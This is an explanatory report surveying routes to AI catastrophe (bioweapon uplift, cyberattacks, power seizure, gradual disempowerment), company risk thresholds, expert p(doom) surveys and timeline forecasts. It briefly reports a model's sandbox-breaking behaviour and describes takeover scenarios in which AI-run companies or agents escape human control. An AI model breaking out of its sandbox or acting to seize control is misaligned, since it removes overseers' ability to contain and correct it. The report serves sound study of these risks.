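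*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group had the leading models of the time, without the usual safety filters.

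The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI managed it (5.2%), against five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The people who had it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added later, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered people somewhat or more than doubled their chances.

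The main result is less reassuring than it looks because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish. At the actual rate, they calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. However, they provided a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

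Why people failed also matters. Better models may not change much if novices mostly lack skills that can only come from practice, but later models could do better if the problem was bad advice. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of their findings, the AI often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. This makes it risky to apply the 2025 result to the models of late 2026.

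No completed laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published. The newest trial is much smaller and involves only planning. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes giving novices five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either the company's own Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3. The comparison can show whether releasing Beam adds to the danger from an existing model, but not whether the plans would work. Reflection's own laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

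Other recent evidence comes mostly from tasks done on computers. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The gap between digital and physical work may shrink as laboratories automate. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, leading models matched or exceeded human experts, and one model wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA.

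Novices may be the wrong people to study. The review suggests that users with some university training could gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can spot bad answers. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. This is evidence that people with relevant skills have attempted misuse, but not that AI would have been decisive for them.

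Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that the overall danger has grown much, because attackers face other obstacles. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* seem to take these obstacles into account. They predicted that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That is much less than a fivefold increase, but doubling the chance of such an outbreak would still be very bad.

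Defences are improving too. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to prevent misuse and speed up work on vaccines and medicines. The United States has new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough, and frontier companies' filters don't cover the fairly small specialised models made elsewhere that can design toxins or bacteria-infecting viruses.

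A successful attack would most likely cause a terrible disaster from which humanity could recover. Killing everyone would require reaching people in remote places and overcoming every attempt at isolation or treatment. In Critch and Tsimerman's pathogen scenario, the robotics company has to send drones after people everywhere, and even then it keeps a vaccine for its own staff.

### Large cyberattacks

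A large cyberattack starts with a flaw in widely used software. The attacker has to turn the flaw into a working exploit, break into many important systems and do damage faster than defenders can repair it. AI could speed up every stage and let a few people do work that used to take a large team.

The evidence about the early stages is strong. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for cybersecurity work, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws. An unnamed security firm said every other frontier model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

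Defenders can use the same ability first. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find flaws in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers says each round has left fewer and subtler flaws. This defense works better for a browser that updates itself than for a water company with twenty-year-old control software, because a fix protects only the people who install it.

Cyberattacks could kill many people by disabling hospitals, power or water, but the survivors could repair the systems, so it is hard to see how an attack could cause extinction directly. It could still contribute to extinction by one of the other routes, for example if thieves stole a dangerous model and removed its safeguards.

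### Seizure of power by a small group

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the country and workers to keep producing, so any of these groups could bring a ruler down by refusing. AI could remove this protection. A group that controlled the most capable systems could use them to replace analysts, administrators and eventually soldiers. Once the group no longer needed many people's cooperation, it could ignore courts and elections, and use AI surveillance to find opponents before they organised.

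Critch and Tsimerman imagine a corporate version in which robotics companies become self-sufficient and able to defend themselves, and their employees gradually become more loyal to the company than to their country. Employees who disagree resign, leaving nobody inclined to object. The scenario is fictional, but this detail is plausible enough to cast doubt on the idea that resigning is always the safe choice.

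One objection is that a company trying to seize power would face rivals at the frontier and its own government, all with every reason to stop it. Much of the work of ruling is also physical, such as making arrests, and robots that could do it would take years to build in large numbers. The reply is that recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one, and that the group seizing power could be a government, which already has an army. Neither side has evidence comparable to the biology trial, since researchers can't test a coup experimentally.

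This route probably wouldn't end in extinction, since the people in charge would want to survive and might want others to rule over. The danger is that their regime could be permanent. Dictators die and their supporters desert them, but an AI system could enforce the same regime for centuries. A global regime of this kind would be an existential catastrophe, like the dictatorship in Greaves's example. A coup in one country, while others stayed free, would more likely be a disaster that people could eventually reverse.

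### A gradual loss of human influence

Researchers call the last route gradual disempowerment. Critch and Tsimerman credit Kulveit and colleagues (2025) with arguing that humans might slowly lose control of the economy, politics and culture. Critch and Tsimerman also describe their own scenario, which involves no intent to kill. It begins with changes that people welcome. Customers prefer dealing with machines because they find them more patient. Politicians then rely on AI advisers that are better at explaining policies and finding compromises, and eventually some politicians all but promise to approve whatever the AI recommends. Measurable parts of the economy improve, and many people benefit.

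Governments stay attentive to people because they need taxpayers, and companies do so because they need workers and customers. If AI systems do nearly all the work and make most of the purchases, that reason weakens, and the economy can grow without most humans gaining anything from it. Anyone who resists this change falls behind. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts AI may worry about a rival that won't.

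A sceptic will say that people can see this coming and, while they still own the companies and have the vote, could tax the machines' output and share it out. This seems a good reply for the early stages, and in Critch and Tsimerman's story humans lose control only after some large political changes, including votes for robots. The reply weakens later, when people trying to change course would depend on AI systems for advice, news and the running of the state.

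This loss of influence would be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent. People could regain their influence as long as they could still take the work back. Extinction would require a further step, such as the switch from crops to solar panels in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

AI companies have named levels of ability that call for stronger precautions, separate from the legal definitions of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and CB-2 covers novel ones. In its September 2026 system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but judged, with some uncertainty, that it had not reached CB-2.

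Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the evidence from an exercise in which experts used the model for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated the experts' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no expert report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second cyber threshold, which requires a model to carry out entire operations alone and develop new methods of attack.

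Anthropic's precautions against misuse depend on the customer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks most biology research and high-risk hacking tasks, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, which is less restricted.

Zvi agrees with the verdict on CB-2 but asks what result would have changed it. The same question applies to any threshold that rests on judgement, and even a numerical threshold can be disputed. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the speed of its AI research, which also matters for concentrated power because a company that passed it could get far ahead of its rivals. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.88 times (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28), and Anthropic put it below two in its system card. A day after the release, Anthropic said in a filing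 for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to those for AI research and novel weapons, so verdicts from before and after the updates may not be comparable.

### What an employee could know

These details matter for the second premise of the risk-to-duty argument. An employee could know that a model did much better on a weapons test than the published summary suggests, or that managers moved a threshold after seeing the results. The August risk report contains a real example. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months. Anthropic eventually disclosed this, but until then no outsider could have discovered it by thinking carefully about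 AI.

The argument for extinction through loss of control relies more on general reasoning about goals, training and power, which is why Gowers could reconsider his view after reading a book. An employee may be able to judge better whether the reasoning fits current models, but an outsider can assess most of it.

Of the routes to catastrophe in this section, biology and cyberattacks show the clearest contrast between what employees know and what the public knows. Evidence of gradual disempowerment is mostly public, in figures on jobs and investment. Evidence of a planned seizure of power could be as secret as any test result, but no company threshold described here measures it directly. Employees might also have reassuring evidence about biological weapons, such as an unpublished trial showing that a new model hardly helped anyone, and the public would have reason to want that result too.

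## How probable experts think the catastrophe is

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the BBC that there is a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives his estimate as about 50%. He may have changed his mind, but the two figures could also be consistent, because a p(doom) can include outcomes other than extinction and needn't have a deadline.

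### What a probability has to specify

Besides the event and the period, a speaker has to specify any condition, and well-known estimates differ on all three.

In late 2025 a team at MIT asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of these risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The team defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A series of expensive cyberattacks could meet that definition without killing anyone. Hinton's estimate is for a different risk, but NDTV mentions the MIT study just after it and gives 10% for both, so a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

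The period an estimate covers can matter as much as the event it describes. If the risk of extinction were a constant 1% a year, the total risk would be about 10% over a decade and a little over 50% by 2100, so two people who agreed completely could give very different numbers because they were estimating over different periods.

The conditions attached to an estimate are easy to overlook. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites three recent estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50% with no date. The third is 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or slowdown. Someone who accepts that 70% but thinks there is an 80% chance of regulation or a slowdown that would remove the danger would put the overall probability at 14%. The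 MIT experts' answers also depended on a condition, with only five risks staying above 10% when they assumed cost-effective precautions.

### Individual estimates, from zero to almost 100%

*The Economics of p(doom)* gives estimates from Yann LeCun's 0% to Eliezer Yudkowsky's almost 100%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99%. Carlsmith's 5% by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%, is near the bottom of this range. Turner's 25% and Christiano's estimate of about 50% are in the middle.

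Some people who work on frontier AI also give high figures. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, Irving compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that an absurdly high number. His colleague Mary Phuong encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

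Others won't give a number. *The Economics of p(doom)* builds scenarios from other people's guesses but makes no prediction, because the uncertainty is so large. Gowers hasn't settled on a position. Even people who have given numbers before sometimes prefer words. In September 2026 Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He named an event and a rough period but no probability, so readers will disagree about how alarming his warning is.

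Collections of individuals' public estimates are a poor guide to what experts in general believe. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes its figures from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. A researcher who has never thought of a number, or who puts the risk at 2% and sees no reason to announce it, is unlikely to appear on such a list, but a survey can reach them.

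### What AI researchers say in surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the October 2023 survey. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them took part.

Nearly everyone answered two questions about an outcome as bad as extinction. For one, they had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than humans, then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the other, they directly estimated the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. This second question had three versions, which AI Impacts assigned at random.

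| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Long-run effect is "extremely bad", assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

This is where the often-quoted "38% to 51%" comes from. Some of the variation makes sense, because a 100-year deadline excludes later catastrophes and should lower the answers, as it did. But the question about control should also have produced lower answers than the general one, because extinction from failing to control AI is one kind of extinction from AI and can't be more likely. Respondents gave it higher probabilities anyway. Different people answered the two versions, so this could partly be chance. Naming a cause may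 also make a disaster easier to imagine, and so seem more likely.

The average depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. On the general question the median was 5%, meaning that half the respondents gave 5% or less and half gave 5% or more, but the mean was 16.2%. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would produce the same two averages, because the one very worried person raises the mean a lot without affecting the median. The real answers were about as spread out as this. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the researchers' answers with those of AI models and reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%.

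People who want to play down the risk tend to prefer the median, and people who want to emphasise it have reason to quote the mean. The median better describes an ordinary respondent. But someone making a decision who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, since the 65% estimate might be the good one. Neither figure shows how widely the respondents disagreed.

About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. So a colleague who is optimistic about AI may not think it's safe.

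AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

The median had therefore doubled in a little over a year, but researchers seem to have become only slightly more worried. People like to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. Across the three versions of the extinction question, the share who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%, and the mean on the general question rose by about two percentage points. Earlier, between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave at least 10% to an extremely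 bad outcome had fallen from 48% to 38%.

These answers were already old when they were published. The respondents gave them before the hacking incidents of July 2026 and the release of that year's models. Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% chose faster progress. The two surveys' questions differ too much to measure how far opinion has moved. Researchers could also want to slow down for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as jobs.

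### Who answers and who doesn't

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey didn't take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. It's reasonable to suspect this, because AI Impacts has links to the AI safety community.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that the effect was large. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and the group paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few quit when they saw the word "extinction". The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to spread alarm.

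This check works well for the median but is less reassuring about the mean, which a few very worried respondents can raise. Other biases might lower the results. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and gave a higher median when they did. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents staff at frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. The biggest surveys of AI researchers therefore hardly reach the employees whose duties this report examines.

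Self-selection can have a far greater effect when people turn up because of the subject. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety community answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, who answered a version of AI Impacts' general question beforehand. People who dismissed the risk presumably stayed away. The organisers had also added "unimpeded" to the question, which some of the audience may have taken to mean that nobody would try to slow AI down.

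The safety leaders' answers are still worth considering, because these leaders have probably studied the arguments more closely than anyone else. But most of them chose their careers because they already found the arguments convincing, and a survey can't separate what they learned from what they believed when they started. The Palisade interviews have the same problem, because their makers found people through their own contacts and admit that members of safety teams are over-represented.

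### Why few researchers name extinction as their main worry

A University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), seems to contradict all of this. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

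The two results are compatible because the questions are different. A homeowner may worry most about damp because she sees it every day and can do something about it. She may also think her house has a 1% chance of burning down, which is high for a house, and may well have insurance against it. In the same way, a researcher can think there's a 10% chance of extinction eventually and still worry most about fake videos in the next election.

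AI Impacts' own data show the same pattern within a single group. In the December 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% thought so about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. Yet the same respondents gave a median probability of 10% to extinction or severe disempowerment.

The 3% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. The team put another 4% of responses in a separate category for alignment and control, and 4% in one for concentration of power. Some of these respondents may have been thinking of the routes to catastrophe described in earlier sections. But existential risk would still be a minority concern if all of these answers were added to its category, so the main finding would not change.

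O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts asking researchers for a probability, which they think treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the framing of the extinction question, and reports critics' complaint that speculation about the future distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI Impacts considers the London survey's methods weaker. The London team used responses from only about 4% of the people it invited, and it didn't pay anyone to take part.

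A direct question about extinction can prompt someone who had never considered it to come up with a number. But an open question that lets people name only one worry can't show what they think of their second or fifth. The London result is useful for judging whether extinction preoccupies researchers, but it is very weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

### Superforecasters and experts

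Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute has therefore compared experts with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events in many fields. In its 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as high.

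The gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts is less certain than it looks, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Grace and colleagues quote 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. The tournament question was also narrower than the one in AI Impacts' surveys. It covered only extinction, so forecasters should have excluded scenarios in which humans survive under permanent AI control. This difference alone could explain why the tournament's experts gave a lower figure than AI Impacts' respondents did in 2024.

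Superforecasters think AI is likely to cause serious harm. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in May and June 2026 how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

So the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about a smaller disaster. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in their people and dates, but it suggests that the disagreement is mostly about what happens after something goes badly wrong. Carlsmith's table has the same gap between damage of over $1 trillion and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Someone who expects governments to react strongly to the first disaster can think such a disaster quite likely and extinction very unlikely.

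### Why the experts disagree

One explanation is that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Similarly, respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

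This may show that the arguments persuade people who take the time to understand them. But people's initial views could also determine how much they read, since a researcher who finds the idea of an AI takeover absurd after ten minutes has little reason to continue. People who have studied a lot of theology are probably more likely than average to believe in God, but few atheists would take that as evidence that God exists. Gowers is one clear case of someone who read more and became more worried. To separate the two explanations, one would need to persuade sceptics who wouldn't normally read about the subject to do so, and see whether their views change.

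According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Field also identifies two camps. People who think of AI as a tool that humans can control have a low p(doom), while those who think of it as an agent that humans may be unable to control have a high one. This difference affects how they interpret new evidence. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, could make both camps more confident. Someone in the first could see badly configured software and blame the people who configured it. Someone in the second could see agents that pursued a goal through every obstacle, and wonder what would happen if the goal were more ambitious.

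Experts also give low estimates for different reasons. LeCun doubts that AI systems would have a drive for power. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence would quickly give AI systems control. Klainerman doubts that AI can sustain its own improvement. He points out that current systems get better at objectives that humans give them, and asks what objective would have led a machine to discover calculus or the theory of evolution. He accepts that AI has made impressive progress in mathematics, but he expects new concepts to keep coming from people for the foreseeable future.

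These sceptics therefore wouldn't all respond to the same evidence. If an AI system invented an important new theory, that should greatly trouble Klainerman, but it would hardly affect Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument doesn't depend on how clever the machine is. Worried people disagree among themselves too. Someone who fears a dictatorship run with AI might become more worried if alignment turned out to be easy.

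Experts' views may also be influenced by where they work, or at least correlate with it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked about AI systems that do AI research, but didn't ask for a p(doom). Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path from today's systems to automated AI research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

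The interviewees offered explanations for this divide. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism, and one said that raising such scenarios at a university can make you look like a crackpot. People at companies said that strong believers tend to leave universities for industry. Sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. If all of this is true, neither group's opinion is a neutral reading of the evidence, and anyone who discounts one group for its incentives should discount the other as well.

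One company researcher gave a different kind of explanation. He said that he had watched progress from the inside for years and had seen the arguments for an imminent slowdown fail one after another. This could be evidence that outsiders lack, or the overconfidence of someone who has only worked there during good years. The interviews don't show which, and the sample is small. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and Field and colleagues found ten of them through professional contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers, and through recommendations from earlier participants.

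### Whether the estimates rest on any knowledge

Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasts of this kind rest on no special knowledge. Even Christiano admits that no quantitative model or comparable past events support them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how people instead arrive at a number by weighing up how fast AI will progress, how difficult alignment is and how well governments will respond. A machine-learning researcher knows a lot about the first two but perhaps no more than a newspaper reader about the third.

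The effects of question wording support the objection. In the Forecasting Research Institute's work, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that their median dates for very similar milestones differed by more than 69 years depending on the framing.

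Their record on AI progress is also mixed. In 2023 AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. Less than three years later, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in October 2026 it released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts. Klainerman, who is not an enthusiast, accepts that many of the claimed results are correct. The researchers had greatly underestimated how soon their own field would reach this milestone. Earlier respondents may have made the opposite mistake. For 15 of the 18 tasks AI Impacts has asked about since 2016, the 2023 respondents gave later dates than the 2016 ones, so at least one of the two groups was wrong.

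Superforecasters have better records, but on questions that resolve soon. In the spring of 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that every group's median was between three and four hours, up from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey. METR added a new model to its measurements before the survey closed. Forecasters can learn from feedback like this, but feedback on extinction would come too late to use, so it's an open question whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to forecasting extinction.

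Agreement on a number wouldn't solve the problem either. Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers'. He doubts that these are independent judgements, because 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and the models had probably learned from published polls. More expensive models gave higher figures, which may be informative, but price is only a rough guide to ability. Someone who asks a few chatbots about the risk will come away thinking there is a consensus of about 10%, when there is none among people.

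AI Impacts has two replies to the objection. First, people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been a good reason for everyone else to relax if it were true. The surveys show that it's false, even if the estimates are inaccurate. Second, guessing is unavoidable. Whether a government allows or forbids a company to train a more powerful model, its decision depends on an estimate of the danger, and if nobody states that estimate, nobody will have examined it.

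Both replies seem right, but the second shows only that a decision needs some judgement about the risk, not that a survey's median is a good one. AI Impacts itself says that its figures are rough and that people should respond with more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers. A sensible decision-maker might also ask whether the same choice would make sense at 1% and at 20%, instead of relying on a single figure.

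The first premise of the risk-to-duty argument is that the risk is serious, and the surveys give it limited support. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one chance in 260 that AI kills everyone this century, and few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing. But a critic who thinks all these numbers are guesses will think the same of 0.38%, and the effect of showing people example odds suggests that lower answers are easy to produce. The survey results don't rule out this objection, but they do show that more than a few eccentrics take the danger seriously. An employee who believes in the danger therefore can't be dismissed as an eccentric, and a colleague who doesn't believe in it isn't ignoring a settled expert view.

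## How soon experts think it could come

People who discuss "AI timelines" may mean any of three dates. The first is when AI will match human professionals at most of their work, which is roughly how OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. The second is when AI will be able to do AI research without human researchers. The third is when a catastrophe could follow.

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) argues that AI will improve faster at AI research than at other work, partly because a computer can check whether code runs but not whether a poem is good. So companies might automate their own researchers well before anyone automates legal work. A catastrophe might never come, or it could come before either, since a terrorist wouldn't need a superhuman AI researcher to cause one with a pathogen.

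A predicted date for catastrophe can refer to different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome, from the points when AI is visibly in charge and when everyone is dead. He quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who is very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee complained in reply that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean milder outcomes such as gradual disempowerment.

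### What forecasters and companies expect

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes regular forecasts and is known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) predicts when AI will automate coding, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts when it will automate AI research. OpenAI set itself a target in *Research acceleration* (2026). Futunn, an investor news feed, quotes a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Dario Amodei warns about the next few months in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, as does Paul Christiano in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

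| Who | Event | Date | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 | Median forecast |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 | Forecast, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown |
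| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Forecast, presumably on the same assumption |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | March 2028 | Company target |
| Clark, May 2026 | Recursive self-improvement occurs | 60% by the end of 2028 | Personal forecast |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A group of AI agents could take control of "the entire internet" | Within 6–12 months | Fear |
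| Christiano, November 2026 | A disaster kills very large numbers of people, or the government is overthrown | In six months | "Reasonable chance" |

The first five rows are about what AI will be able to do, and only the last two describe a possible catastrophe. OpenAI and the AI Futures Project also disagree about automated research more than their dates suggest. OpenAI wants a system that works under supervision by March 2028, while the AI Futures Project expects a system that outdoes the best humans, a much more demanding milestone, to arrive sooner. Zvi puts the chance of reaching that harder milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down.

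The table includes no sceptics. Mother Jones describes the people who make these forecasts as a small world (Christiano is married to a researcher at METR) and adds that even most of them think extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Sceptics seldom offer a rival date, because someone who thinks AI still needs a breakthrough in creativity or memory can't work out when it will come by extending a trend. Of the 21 researchers who gave Field a clear answer in 2025, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers and nine did not, so this small sample was close to evenly split.

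### How one forecast moved three years in three months

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had hardly changed. By November, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The main reason was an investigation in which METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's central measurement, a 1.9-fold increase in the growth of scores on an index that combines many tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and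 colleagues also arrive at 1.7. Under the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

They then extended the new trend in several ways. The simple methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only their model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027.

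The February date deserves the least weight because it comes from the unusual runs of a model that had just made a bad prediction, and Lifland and colleagues haven't worked out why the model was wrong. The simple methods agree better with each other, but several depend on Anthropic's figures or its employees' impressions, so one misleading source could affect all of those. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they doubt these would change the main conclusion. Their forecast moved three years in three months, and it could also move back.

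### Whether the speed-up compounds

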